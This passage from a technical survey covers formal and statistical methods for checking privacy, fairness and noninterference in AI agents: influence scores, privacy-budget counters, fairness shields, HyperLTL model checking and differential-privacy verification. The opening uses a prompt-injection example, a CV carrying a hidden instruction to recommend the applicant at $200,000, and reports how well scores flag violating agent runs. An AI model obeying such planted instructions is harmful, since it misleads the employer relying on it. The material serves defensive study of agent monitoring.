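½ log det(I + τM),

where the matrix M describes how strongly the probabilities of the next word respond to a disturbance in each direction. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The hidden instruction contributes 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, the employer's own criteria 27, and the rest of the context 16.

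Štorek and colleagues give a Lean-checked proof that the true flow of information is at most this score plus an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ approaches zero. The guarantee therefore covers only tiny disturbances. Replacing one account number with another is a larger change, and the theorem doesn't limit how much that would alter the output, so a low score can't prove noninterference, even approximately.

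The score is more useful for deciding which passages to examine more closely. Štorek and colleagues tested whether it could distinguish runs that violated a policy from runs that did not. They used the 50 highest-scoring words or word fragments, with labels showing which ones were malicious or private. Given one run of each kind, the test ranked the violating run higher about 91% of the time on AgentDojo, but only 75% of the time on a benchmark for leaks of private data.

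The objection concerns how much useful work an agent can do under such a rule, and the low completion rates of several systems support it. It does not affect Garby and colleagues' theorem, which holds however strongly one word influences another. An agent that must keep secrets with certainty still needs labels, because an influence score does not guarantee secrecy.

### A counter for a privacy budget

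Differential privacy can be replaced by a rule on single trajectories because privacy losses add up. Suppose that a mechanism publishes a₁ and satisfies differential privacy with ε₁, and that a second one then publishes a₂ and satisfies it with ε₂, using fresh randomness. For neighbouring datasets x and y,

Pr(a₁, a₂ | x) = Pr(a₁ | x) · Pr(a₂ | x, a₁) ≤ e^(ε₁ + ε₂) · Pr(a₁, a₂ | y).

Publishing both answers therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε₁ + ε₂, even if the choice of the second mechanism depends on the first answer. In approximate differential privacy, the δ values also add.

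An agent can keep a running total of its privacy loss in its state and refuse any answer that would take the total over its budget. Suppose it uses randomised response, with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.099 per answer, and has a budget of 3.3. Three answers bring the total to 3.296. The agent refuses a fourth, which would bring it to 4.394. The rule is a safety property because any violation happens at a specific step of a single trajectory, when the total first exceeds 3.3. The rule also turns privacy into a set of forbidden states, and a learning agent can learn to save its budget for the most useful questions.

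The counter rises according to the most revealing answers that could have occurred, not the ones that did. Suppose somebody answers the same question twice by randomised response, first yes and then no. This pair of answers has probability 3/4 × 1/4 if the truth is yes and 1/4 × 3/4 if it is no. The two probabilities are equal, so an observer learns nothing about the truth, but the counter still rises by 2.197.

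With a single counter, the agent can also refuse harmless questions about other people. If each of four answers uses a different person's data, nobody's privacy loss exceeds ln 3, but the agent still refuses to give the fourth. With a separate counter for each person, it could give that answer, as long as the choice of whose data to use doesn't itself depend on private data. Repeating a published answer adds no privacy loss if the agent reuses the stored answer instead of generating a new one.

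For long series of small losses, simple addition is too pessimistic, because some answers point towards one dataset and others towards its neighbour. The standard advanced composition theorem says that k answers, each with loss ε, together satisfy approximate differential privacy with

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ is a small failure probability that the designer chooses. For 1,000 answers with ε = 0.01, simple addition gives 10. Advanced composition with δ = 10⁻⁸ gives about 2.02, so an agent with a budget of 3.3 could publish all 1,000.

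This theorem assumes that the number of answers and the privacy loss from each are fixed in advance. An agent that explores data may want to ask a more precise question, with a greater privacy loss, because of what it has just learned. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for this situation. A privacy filter stops the agent before its total loss exceeds a fixed budget. A privacy odometer gives an upper bound on the loss so far, without a fixed budget.

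If privacy losses are simply added, the same counter can serve as either a filter or an odometer, and *DDUO* (2021) notes that choosing the losses adaptively does not loosen the bound. But adaptive choice does loosen it under advanced composition. Rogers and colleagues give a filter that matches the standard theorem up to constant factors, and an odometer that is sometimes slightly worse. An odometer's bound is harder to achieve because it must hold whenever the analyst decides to stop. A fairness monitor needs a wider interval for the same reason if an overseer may act on it at any time.

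Much current accounting uses Rényi differential privacy, which measures a kind of average privacy loss, with extra weight on large losses. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) describes this as the state of the art, because Rényi filters are simple and their bounds are as tight when the agent chooses its losses adaptively as when the losses are fixed in advance. Odometers for this variant are less exact. According to *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025), they run several filters with different budgets and report the smallest budget not yet exceeded. With budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, a loss of 2.1 would be reported as 4.

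These counters add up numbers that somebody has assigned to each step, so the total bounds the privacy loss only if those numbers are correct. Suppose a programming error makes the first coin in randomised response always land tails, so that every answer is truthful. The counter still records ln 3 per answer and allows three answers, although the first has already revealed the secret. The log looks the same as a correct program's. Someone therefore has to prove the ε of each step by comparing the step's output on neighbouring datasets. The counter only makes it possible to do this comparison one step at a time instead of over whole trajectories.

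The counter must also keep its value across restarts. If an agent begins each run with a fresh budget of 3.3 and uses the same person's data in ten runs, the total loss can reach 33. CaMeL's retry loop had a similar flaw, because each attempt started without the previous attempt's labels.

### Shields that balance the record

A fairness shield changes some of a decision-maker's decisions so that the record meets a fairness target. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, describe one that needs to know only each applicant's group, the recommended decision and the cost of changing it. For demographic parity, it must ensure that after T decisions

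|approvals₀ / applicants₀ − approvals₁ / applicants₁| ≤ κ,

where the subscripts denote the two groups and κ is the permitted gap. Anyone can check this from a single record, so it is a trace property, unlike demographic parity itself.

The designer computes the lowest-penalty way to meet the target by working backwards from the last decision. A final record has zero penalty if it meets the target and infinite penalty if it does not. At each earlier point, the shield compares the expected penalty of keeping the recommendation with that of changing it, and chooses the lower. The computation depends on the four counts in the formula and not on the order of past decisions, so it takes polynomial instead of exponential time. The shield needs a forecast of future applicants and recommendations, but the final record meets the target even if the forecast is wrong, and the error only increases the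 penalty from interventions.

Such shields tend to leave decisions alone until the record is close to the limit, and then overrule the decision-maker completely. The energy shields of Cano and colleagues intervene at random instead, with a probability that increases as the record becomes less balanced. In their simplest example, a website shows advertisements from two companies, and each should get half the space. Let p be the probability that the website's own program picks company A, and μ the share that A has had so far. The designer chooses a pivot κ, which here is a share and not a tolerance, and a bowl-shaped "energy function" ζ, which is zero at the pivot and rises on both sides of it. If μ is above the pivot, the shield changes a choice of A into B with probability ζ(μ). If μ is at or below the pivot, it changes B into A with that probability. The probability that A gets the next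 advertisement is therefore

- p + (1 − p)ζ(μ) if μ ≤ κ,
- p(1 − ζ(μ)) if μ > κ.

In the long run, the share settles where this probability equals μ. Suppose that p = 0.65, κ = 0.5 and ζ(μ) = 4(μ − 0.5)². The share then approaches 0.615, not 0.5, because the shield becomes weaker as the share gets closer to the pivot. To reach 0.5, the designer has to put the pivot below 0.5 and choose ζ so that

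ζ(0.5) = (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.65 ≈ 0.23.

At a share of 0.5, A then gets the next advertisement with probability 0.65 × 0.77 = 0.5. The shield ends up changing 15% of all choices, the difference between 0.65 and 0.5.

Cano and colleagues prove that the share converges to the chosen value with probability 1. They also limit the chance that it is outside a tolerated range [L, U] after t decisions. If the range contains both p and κ, and t is not too small, this chance is at most

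e^(−t(L − μ*)²/32) + e^(−t(U − μ*)²/32),

where μ* is the long-run share. With μ* = 0.5 and a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the bound falls below 1% only after about 4,200 decisions. It is a loose bound, and Cano and colleagues calculate the probabilities for the early decisions exactly.

If p is unknown, the shield can estimate it from the original choices, and the share still converges. If p keeps changing, no energy shield can guarantee a single long-run value for the share, but an energy shield can guarantee a range. With ζ(μ) = 4(μ − 0.5)², the share eventually stays between about 0.25 and 0.75 however p changes.

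The same method works for the gap between two groups' approval rates. Suppose a bank would approve 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. To bring the gap to zero, ζ(0) must be 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23. In the long run, the shield turns 23% of group 0's approvals into refusals and 23% of group 1's refusals into approvals, so both approval rates are about 54%.

Cano and colleagues compared energy shields with two versions of the older shields on three standard datasets, using several classifiers. One version reuses the same precomputed shield in every period, and the other computes a new one for each period. The table gives averages after 500 decisions.

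| Shield | Final gap in approval rates | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Older shield, reused | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Older shield, recomputed | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The older shields allowed a gap of 0.15, and the recomputed shield intervened only as much as necessary. The energy shield had the same short-term limit and a long-term target of 0.075.

### A balanced record and a fair policy

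Shields interfere with fair policies as well as unfair ones. If a bank decides by fair coin tosses, some short logs will have a large gap between the groups by chance, and a shield has to change at least one decision in each log whose gap would exceed the limit. It may then refuse one applicant and approve an identical one a week later because the record has changed. The shield also uses each applicant's group directly, so it violates noninterference when the group is treated as the secret.

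A shield that enforces one definition of fairness can make a policy less fair by another. Suppose the bank in the earlier example, which approves 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, approves exactly the applicants who would repay. Its policy then satisfies equal opportunity. After the energy shield equalises the approval rates, only 77% of the applicants in group 0 who would repay get a loan, compared with 100% in group 1. Cano and colleagues' older shields can enforce equal opportunity instead, but only if the true outcome becomes known after each decision, and a bank does not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

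A policy can violate demographic parity even if the two groups' approval rates are equal in every run. Suppose a bank has ten applicants a week. In odd weeks, nine come from group 0 and one from group 1, and the bank approves them all. In even weeks, one comes from group 0 and nine from group 1, and the bank refuses them all. The approval rates are equal every week, so a shield that starts a new record each Monday never intervenes. Yet overall the bank approves 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1. A shield that keeps one record across all the weeks would detect the gap by the end of the second week.

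## What formal verification can prove, and about which systems

Monitors and shields work with the trajectories that an agent produces. Formal verification starts from a description of the agent and its environment, and proves a requirement for every trajectory they could produce. It can therefore prove properties that no finite set of observations can establish, such as that an agent's output never depends on a secret. But it needs a description that a computer can analyse completely, and nobody has one for most large learned policies.

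### Two copies side by side

Self-composition turns a comparison between two trajectories into a requirement on a single trajectory. The verifier builds a combined system from two copies of the agent, gives both the same public inputs and lets their secrets differ. Each trajectory of the combined system then contains one trajectory from each copy.

In the one-bit example, let h and a be the secret and output of one copy, and h′ and a′ those of the other. If the agent publishes its secret, the combined system can produce the trajectory h=0, h′=1, a=0, a′=1, which alone breaks the rule a = a′. If the agent always publishes 0, every combined trajectory obeys the rule. The rule is an ordinary safety property of the combined system, so a tool that checks speed limits can also check this rule.

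For an agent that runs for many steps, the verifier looks for an invariant, a statement about the two copies that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and implies that the public outputs agree. Suppose an agent computes each output from its notes (m in one copy, m′ in the other) and the latest public input. If its secrets never affect its notes, m = m′ is an invariant and proves noninterference for runs of any length. If an agent copies a secret into its notes at step 3 and publishes it at step 10, m = m′ fails at step 3. That failure alone doesn't prove a leak, because an agent might never publish the note. The verifier would then need a subtler invariant to prove noninterference.

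Coenen and colleagues point out that, in complexity theory, this check is no harder than checking a requirement on single trajectories. But the combined system is much larger, since two copies of a system with 1,000 states have a million combined states.

### Mixing "for all" and "there exists"

HyperLTL expresses the requirement on two copies as

∀π ∀π′. □(l_π = l_π′) → □(o_π = o_π′).

Here π and π′ are trajectories, l is the public input, o is the public output, and □ means "at every step". The coin-tossing policy violates this formula, just as it violates observational determinism.

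Generalised noninterference accepts that policy, but its formula also contains "there exists":

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. □(h_π = h_π″) ∧ □(o_π′ = o_π″).

One violating pair of trajectories is enough to refute the first formula. To refute the second, a verifier has to show that some pair has no matching third trajectory, so it must track the set of states that a third trajectory could have reached. A system with twenty states has more than a million possible sets.

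Model checking is verification by exhaustive analysis of a finite model. Pacheco (2026), in *OmegaHyper*, describes how a model checker called AutoHyper handles a formula of the form "for every π there is a π′":

1. It translates the condition on the two trajectories into an automaton that reads them side by side.
2. It combines this automaton with the system that produces π′. The result accepts every π that has a suitable partner.
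3. It builds the complement, an automaton that accepts every π without a partner.
4. It checks whether the system can produce any trajectory that the complement accepts.

Step 3 can increase the automaton's size exponentially. According to Finkbeiner, checking a formula with only one kind of quantifier takes memory that grows logarithmically with the system's size. With one switch between "for all" and "there exists", the memory can grow polynomially, and each further switch adds another exponential. Most requirements of practical interest have at most one switch.

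Pacheco's main example is a small program with three threads. One thread compares an internal number, the mask, with a secret PIN. The other two use the mask to set and clear bits of a public result, and the comparison determines which of them runs first. The requirement is that for every run in which all threads keep getting turns, there is a run with a different PIN and the same final result.

The requirement fails if the mask can start at any value. The mask counts down, and if it reaches the PIN, the comparison changes the order of the threads, which affects the result. In Pacheco's counterexample, the last bit of the result is 0 exactly when the PIN is 001. The requirement holds in a second model, which differs by a single line and has the mask start below the PIN, so the mask can never reach the PIN.

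Even with three-bit numbers, the leaky version has 9,342 states if the model checker lists them all. OmegaHyper reduces this to 731 by not creating separate states for the PIN, which never changes, or for the choice of thread, which is free at every step. On 120 published benchmarks, it improved on earlier model checkers of this kind by up to several orders of magnitude. Tools that examine only a limited number of steps can still find short counterexamples in larger systems, but they usually can't prove that a requirement holds.

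### Finding the matching trajectory step by step

Coenen and colleagues avoid the computationally demanding complement by treating the formula as a game between two players. The first player moves through copies of the system to build the trajectories quantified by "for all". The second responds to each move in another copy to build the trajectory quantified by "there exists". If the second player has a winning strategy, the formula is true.

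For the coin-tossing policy, the strategy takes the secret from the first trajectory and chooses the toss result that gives the second trajectory's output. Supplying such a strategy removes the "there exists" from the property, so the verifier can check the copies side by side as before. HYPRL's function from the firefighter's route to the medic's has the same role, but HYPRL learns it by trial and error and proves nothing about it.

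The second player may have no winning strategy even when the formula is true, because it cannot see the future. Suppose a system can publish any sequence of bits, and for every trajectory there must be another whose first bit equals the original's second bit. Such a trajectory always exists, but the second player has to choose its first bit before seeing the bit it must match. Coenen and colleagues solve this by adding a prophecy variable, with which the first player announces its next bit. The second player has to succeed only if the announcement is correct. Prophecy variables do not cover every case, but this limitation never caused a problem in their experiments.

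The game gives wrong answers for formulas that begin with "there exists". For example, the same system cannot have a trajectory whose second bit equals the first bit of every trajectory, because first bits vary. But a player who has seen the opponent's first bit can copy it one step later and win. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, prevent this by giving each trajectory its own player, who sees only the trajectories that come earlier in the formula. Games in which several players have limited information are undecidable in general (no algorithm can solve them all), but these games are solvable because each player sees everything that the players before it see.

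The restricted game can prove formulas with any pattern of quantifiers. It can prove every true formula of the form "there exists, for all", but it can miss true formulas of the form "for all, there exists". The negation of a formula of the second form has the first form, so applying the game to the negation in those cases gives a complete method for any formula with one quantifier switch. A winning strategy also serves as a certificate that others can check without repeating the search.

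A planner can use the same logic to find a suitable behaviour rather than check an existing one. In *Hyperproperties for Robotics*, Wang, Nalluri and Pajic (2019) use a constraint solver to find two different routes to a robot's goal that look identical to an observer. They limit the number of steps, and the solver does not need to build the combined system. A solution guarantees that an alternative route exists, but not that the robot is equally likely to take it. According to Finkbeiner, finding a system from scratch that satisfies a HyperLTL formula is undecidable, but removing actions from a given finite model until it satisfies the formula is decidable.

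### Comparing probabilities

HyperLTL formulas contain no probabilities, so verifying probabilistic noninterference requires other methods. If a fixed policy acts in a small known environment, a verifier can calculate the probability of each event by solving linear equations and compare the probabilities. Questions about all possible policies, or about whether a suitable one exists, are much harder. Several logics can express such questions for Markov decision processes, but the general problem is undecidable.

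*Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues, 2025) connects this difficulty with planning for agents that cannot communicate. An ordinary solver applied to two copies of a decision process finds a joint policy, in which each copy may react to the other's state. But when the copies represent separate runs, neither has access to the other's state. In one example, two robots on a 16-cell grid should both reach a target, with a particular robot arriving first. Each move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. The best plan for the robot that should arrive second is to take a detour near the target, but only if it hasn't already lost time by slipping.

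Pontiggia and colleagues present an algorithm that computes the best joint policy and tries to split it into separate ones. If this fails, the algorithm excludes that joint policy and continues searching. They also prove that planning without a time limit is undecidable, even when each agent sees its own state fully.

Gerlach and colleagues find a large class of questions that computers can answer, often in polynomial time. These questions are about how the probabilities of separate events compare, such as reaching state s and reaching state t. Once a policy is fixed, a verifier can calculate each probability on the original model without pairing up trajectories. The class excludes questions such as whether two runs always visit s at the same steps, because the verifier would have to analyze two copies of the model side by side.

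One of their examples is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one. Take two random bits. If they differ, return the first, and otherwise try again. If every bit is 0 with the same probability p, the sequences 01 and 10 both have probability p(1 − p), so the result is fair. Now suppose that p can change from bit to bit between 0.59 and 0.61, perhaps in response to earlier bits. Gerlach and colleagues ask whether the probabilities of returning 0 and 1 always stay within ε of each other:

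1. Let a "policy" choose p for each bit, using any memory and randomness.
2. Give a reward of 1 for returning 0 and −1 for returning 1. The expected reward is then the difference between the two probabilities.
3. Compute the highest and lowest expected reward over all policies, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.
4. Check that both lie between −ε and ε.

The highest reward comes from making the first bit 0 with probability 0.61 and the second with probability 0.59. Each attempt then returns 0 with probability 0.61 × 0.41 = 0.2501 and 1 with probability 0.39 × 0.59 = 0.2301. After allowing for repeated attempts, the probabilities of returning 0 and 1 differ by 0.02/0.4802, or about 0.042. This violates exact fairness but meets the requirement for ε = 0.1.

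In a longer version, each attempt uses more bits and returns the first bit if there are as many zeros as ones. With 200 bits per attempt, the result is no longer fair even to within 0.1. The table compares how long Gerlach and colleagues' tool took on a laptop with how long two tools for more general questions took, with a one-hour limit.

| Bits per attempt | States | Gerlach and colleagues | HyperProb | HyperPAYNT |
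|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Under 1 s | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |
| 20 | 383 | Under 1 s | Over 1 hour | Under 1 s |
| 200 | 39,803 | About 10 s | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour |
| 400 | 159,603 | About 29 min | Out of memory | Over 1 hour |
| 500 | 249,503 | Over 1 hour | Out of memory | Over 1 hour |

Checking time depends on a model's structure as well as its number of states. The coin model is slow to check because it contains many loops. In another test, the tool took less than a minute on a model with eight million states, checking whether a janitor's movements could affect a robot's chance of reaching its goal.

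These problems are easier when policies can use memory and randomness. If policies must be deterministic and memoryless, several kinds of equality become NP-hard to check. Privacy is a further problem because the policies in these models see the whole state, including any secrets. When we added a constraint to a decision process requiring the policy to ignore a secret, we got products of unknowns. Gerlach and colleagues leave models with hidden states to future work.

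### Proofs and refutations of differential privacy

Differential privacy can be proved without calculating output probabilities by using a coupling, which pairs the random choices of two runs. The agent in the earlier example uses a hidden coin toss to decide whether to publish h or its opposite. Two copies with different secrets always disagree if they share the same toss, but always agree if heads in one copy is paired with tails in the other. Because heads and tails are equally likely, the second pairing proves that both secrets give the same output distribution.

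For differential privacy, the paired choices may differ in probability by a factor of up to e^ε. For example, a mechanism might publish a count plus noise η from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|η|/b). If the count is 10 on one dataset and 11 on its neighbour, we can pair noise η in the first run with η − 1 in the second, so that both publish 10 + η. The densities at η and η − 1 differ by at most a factor of e^(1/b), so the mechanism satisfies the inequality with ε = 1/b for these two datasets. The same argument works for any two counts that differ by one.

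Finkbeiner's survey mentions program logics for reasoning about two runs at once, including some for differential privacy. A tool called CheckDP automatically searches for suitable pairings between the random choices in the two runs. Some private mechanisms, such as randomised response, cannot be proved private with a one-to-one pairing. If the true answer is yes, a respondent can say yes either by answering truthfully or by getting heads twice. If the true answer is no, only two heads lead to a yes, so two different sequences of tosses in one run would have to be paired with the same sequence in the other. The proof that the mechanism is private with ε = ln 3 therefore has to compare total probabilities.

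No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is differentially private, so researchers develop separate tools for proving privacy and for refuting it. Chatterjee, Goharshady and Žikelić (2026), in *SuperDP*, refute it by looking for a non-negative score f on outputs whose average differs too much between two neighbouring inputs x and y:

E_x[f] > e^ε · E_y[f].

Differential privacy rules this out, because it limits the ratio for every output and so for any weighted sum. Conversely, if a set of outputs violates the definition, a score of 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere satisfies the inequality above. So a mechanism violates ε-differential privacy exactly when such a score exists.

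In randomised response, if a reported yes scores 1 and a reported no scores 0, the expected score is 3/4 when the true answer is yes and 1/4 when it is no. The ratio of these expected scores is 3, so the mechanism does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any ε below ln 3.

For more complicated programs, SuperDP uses bounds on the expected score. For the upper bound, it assigns each program state a number that is never below its expected value one step later and never below the score at the end. These numbers form a supermartingale as the program runs, so the number at the start is an upper bound on the expected score. A similar construction gives the lower bound. SuperDP writes both bounds and the score as polynomials with unknown coefficients, and a constraint solver searches for coefficients and inputs that together refute the privacy claim.

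For the noisy count with b = 1, SuperDP found true counts of 1.5 and 2.5 and the score 2q² + 393.92q⁴, where q is the published number. The expected scores are about 22,093 and 54,402. Their ratio of 2.46 rules out any ε below 0.90, which is close to the true value of 1.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared SuperDP with CheckDP and with StatDP, which runs the program many times and applies statistical tests. The table shows the largest ε that each tool reported refuting on six of the 15 test programs. The time limit was five minutes per program.

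| Mechanism | True ε | SuperDP | CheckDP | StatDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 1.10 | 1 | Over 15 (wrong) | 1 |
| Geometric noise | 0.69 | 0.6 | Failed | 1.3 (wrong) |
| Private running sums (SmartSum) | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Out of time |
| Noisy maximum | 1 | Out of time | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gaussian noise | None | Over 15 | Not supported | Out of time |
| Almost always publishes 0 | None | Over 15 | Failed | Failed |

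SuperDP did at least as well as the other tools on 13 of the 15 programs. It took less than three seconds on 12 of these and about two minutes on SmartSum. It ran out of time on two programs that compare a noisy number with a threshold, because polynomials are a poor fit for the probability of passing the threshold.

The last row concerns a program that publishes 0 at least 999,999 times in a million. Testing it by sampling takes a huge number of runs, but SuperDP needed only 0.1 seconds because it analyses the code. Chatterjee and colleagues believe CheckDP's wrong answer on randomised response comes from a bug in how it validates counterexamples. A formal tool's verdict therefore depends on its own code being correct. SuperDP covers only pure differential privacy, so it can't refute the approximate guarantees that are usual in machine learning.

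### Neural networks

A verifier can apply self-composition to a neural network by running two copies on inputs that differ only in a protected attribute. For example, a toy credit score with one hidden unit might be 3 · max(0, x + 0.2g − 1), where x is income on a scale from 0 to 5 and g is the applicant's group, 0 or 1. The score ranges from 0 to 12.6, so bounding each applicant's score separately would only prove that two applicants with the same income differ by at most 12.6. Tracking the difference between the two copies lowers that bound to 0.6, because the inputs to the hidden unit differ by 0.2, the maximum can't enlarge that difference, and the output multiplies it by 3.

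Suppose the bank approves applicants who score at least 6. At an income of 2.9, an applicant from group 0 scores 5.7 and one from group 1 scores 6.3, so the network violates noninterference when the group is treated as the secret. The bound still proves that changing the group can't reverse a decision if the score is more than 0.6 from the threshold.

A requirement that similar people get the same decision needs a confidence condition that exempts scores close to the decision threshold, even if the network never uses group membership. If a continuous score leads to both approvals and refusals, some nearly identical applicants must fall on opposite sides of the threshold. But a wide exemption can leave out many of the applicants whose treatment is in question.

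Simple bounds become looser with every layer, and an exact analysis may have to consider each hidden unit both on and off in both copies of the network. The approach therefore works for small networks but not for language models.

### Bounding what one training record can change

The same kind of bound can limit how much a trained model depends on any one person's data. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) builds on a method that computes an interval for each model parameter. The intervals contain every model the same training procedure could have produced if up to k training records had been different.

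Suppose each training step averages the gradients of 100 examples, after limiting each gradient to between −1 and 1. Replacing one example changes the average by at most 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.1, the replacement shifts the updated parameter by at most 0.002 in that step. In later steps the other examples' gradients also become uncertain, because they depend on the parameter, so the interval of possible parameter values keeps growing.

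These intervals help to decide how much noise to add to a model's predictions. Standard methods use the global sensitivity, which is the largest change that one record could cause in any dataset. This may be infinite when a model predicts an unbounded number. The largest change for the actual dataset is often far smaller, but the amount of noise would then itself reveal something about the data. A compromise from earlier work, called smooth sensitivity, is

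max over k of e^(−βk) · A_k,

where A_k is the largest change that one record could cause in any dataset at most k records away from the actual one, and β controls how quickly distant datasets lose weight. Changing one record can therefore change the amount of noise only slightly. Ghitu and Wicker use the parameter intervals to compute an upper bound on this quantity. For pure differential privacy, they then add noise from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of six times this bound divided by ε, with β no greater than ε/6.

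On a simple regression task and on California house prices, their bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than those of a standard method based on global sensitivity. They also obtained finite privacy guarantees where that sensitivity has no known limit.

A second algorithm, Abstract Gradient Sampling, uses such bounds during training, so that the model itself is private. On handwritten digits and film reviews, it clearly outperformed DP-SGD for small ε when both used the same settings, including batch size and learning rate. The comparison doesn't show which would perform better if each were tuned separately. Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that their bounds apply to fewer kinds of models than other private training methods do.

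### Verifying a system without a model

If nobody has a usable description of a system, a verifier can still check some hyperproperties statistically. Ahmadian and Torfah replace "for all" and "there exists" in HyperLTL with averages, maxima and minima over trajectories. For example, the risk that an attacker guesses a user's password in one try is

max over guesses of the average over users of [1 if the guess is right, 0 otherwise].

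The same structure can express the largest average difference in power consumption that changing a smartcard's secret key causes, over all the messages an attacker might send.

Estimating small risks precisely takes many samples. If 1% of users have the most common password, for example, estimating that share to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million samples by Hoeffding's inequality. Estimates of the maximum are more doubtful, because extrapolating from samples assumes that unseen values follow the pattern of the observed ones. An agent that leaks its secret only in response to one rare phrase breaks that assumption.

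### What a proof takes for granted

A proof covers the modeled system, which may differ from the one in use. Pacheco's PIN program keeps its secret only if the mask starts below the PIN, so a deployed version that allows other starting values would leak despite the proof. The model also defines what an observer can see, so a proof about published results does not rule out leaks through response times or power consumption unless the model includes them.

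Somebody must also choose which inputs to compare. In one of SuperDP's test programs, neighbouring inputs are lists of counts in which a single count differs by at most 1. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1 to each count then gives ε = 1. If one person can appear in two counts, the neighbouring inputs differ in both, and the guarantee for that person is only ε = 2. Proofs of individual fairness likewise depend on the chosen similarity measure, and proofs of counterfactual fairness depend on the chosen causal model.

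Privacy proofs usually treat noise as an exact real number, but computers round it. Suppose a program rounds its noise to multiples of 0.1 and adds it to an average, which is 1.00 on one dataset and 1.05 on its neighbour. An output of 1.30 can then come only from the first dataset and 1.35 only from the second, so no finite ε bounds the privacy loss, although the proof for unrounded noise is correct. Ordinary computer arithmetic can cause the same problem on a much finer scale. One remedy is to prove the guarantee for the rounded values the program publishes.

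The random choices must also stay hidden. In randomised response, an attacker who knows the random number generator's seed can reconstruct the coin tosses. The first toss requires a truthful answer half the time, and the attacker then knows that the answer is true.

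## What survives when a policy is restricted, retrained or combined

Agents usually change after someone tests them or proves something about them. Developers block some of their actions, retrain them on newer data and connect them to other agents. Each of these changes can break a privacy or fairness constraint in ways that don't apply to a constraint on single trajectories, such as a speed limit.

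### Removing behaviours

Suppose every trajectory that a robot can produce obeys a speed limit. If a developer removes some of those trajectories, the rest still obey it. If S is the set of trajectories the robot can produce and T is the set that obey the limit, then S ⊆ T, and any S′ ⊆ S also satisfies S′ ⊆ T. Programmers rely on this when they turn a loose specification into a working program by refinement, a series of steps that each only remove behaviours the previous version allowed.

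A refinement can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. Both outputs are possible whatever h is, so it satisfies the requirement that the possible outputs not depend on h. But a programmer who refines the system by choosing one of the three options may choose the last, and the finished program then always outputs h.

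*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) discusses this problem, usually called the refinement paradox, and describes how a malicious developer could exploit it. The developer stores extra information in the program's data, in a form the specification doesn't cover, and uses it to change the results. The paper adds that "paradox" may be too strong a word, because refinement is only guaranteed to preserve what the specification describes, not every property of the specification itself.

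A hyperproperty survives every refinement exactly when it is closed under subsets, meaning that if it permits a set of trajectories, it also permits every subset of that set. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this holds for all hypersafety properties, any violation of which can be shown with finitely many finite trajectories. If the smaller system can produce the trajectories that violate the property, so can the larger one, so the larger system already violated it.

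Refinement thus preserves observational determinism but not generalised noninterference, because it can keep two trajectories and remove a third that the property requires whenever those two are present. Refinement can also break a limit on the mean response time over all runs, since removing the quick runs raises the mean.

The same distinction matters for compilers, which often remove behaviours when they translate programs into machine code. According to *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a secure compiler may still remove behaviours if it only has to preserve hyperproperties that are closed under subsets. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) studies a stricter kind of refinement, due to Attiya and Enea, that preserves all hyperproperties.

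### Taking the likeliest action

Developers often train a randomised policy and then make it deterministic by always taking its most likely action. If the policy uses randomised response and publishes the true value of h with probability 3/4, its most likely action is always to publish h. Making it deterministic therefore turns it into the copying policy, and ε rises from ln 3 to infinity.

Many learned policies, including language models, also have a temperature setting that makes them less random by degrees. At temperature T, the program raises each action's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For randomised response, this divides ε by T.

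| Temperature | Probability of publishing the true h | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.988 | 4.39 |
| 0 (always the likeliest action) | 1 | No finite value |

A very small ε does not protect against this change. Suppose a policy publishes 1 with probability 0.501 when h = 1 and 0.499 when h = 0. Its ε is only about 0.004, but its most likely action is still to publish h. A policy with exactly the same probabilities under both secrets stays private if it breaks ties without using the secret.

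The theorem about hypersafety does not help here, even if each trajectory records the probabilities of its actions. The new policy takes an action with probability 1 that the old policy took with probability 3/4, so its trajectories are not a subset of the old policy's.

Demographic parity can fail in the same way. Suppose a bank approves each applicant in group 0 with probability 0.6. In group 1, half the applicants are each approved with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, which also averages 0.6. If the bank instead always makes the more likely decision for each applicant, it approves all of group 0 but only half of group 1. Wen and colleagues prove that the best fair policy may have to randomise, so sometimes no deterministic policy can perform as well and remain fair.

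A shield can also reveal a secret by restricting a policy. For example, a hospital robot might choose between two corridors by tossing a coin. One corridor contains a patient in isolation, whose location is confidential. Without a shield, the robot's route reveals nothing about where the patient is. If a shield keeps the robot out of the patient's corridor, it enforces the keep-out zone perfectly, but anyone who sees the robot's route can work out where the patient is.

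### Retraining

A retrained policy can do things that the old one never did, so a proof about the old policy no longer applies, even if it only concerns a speed limit. But a shield that checks the speed at every step works with any policy, so the developer can keep the shield when replacing the policy. A proof that two copies of the old policy give the same public outputs doesn't cover two copies of the new one. The developer has to prove it again, unless the guarantee comes from a system such as LLMbda, whose theorem covers every program it runs.

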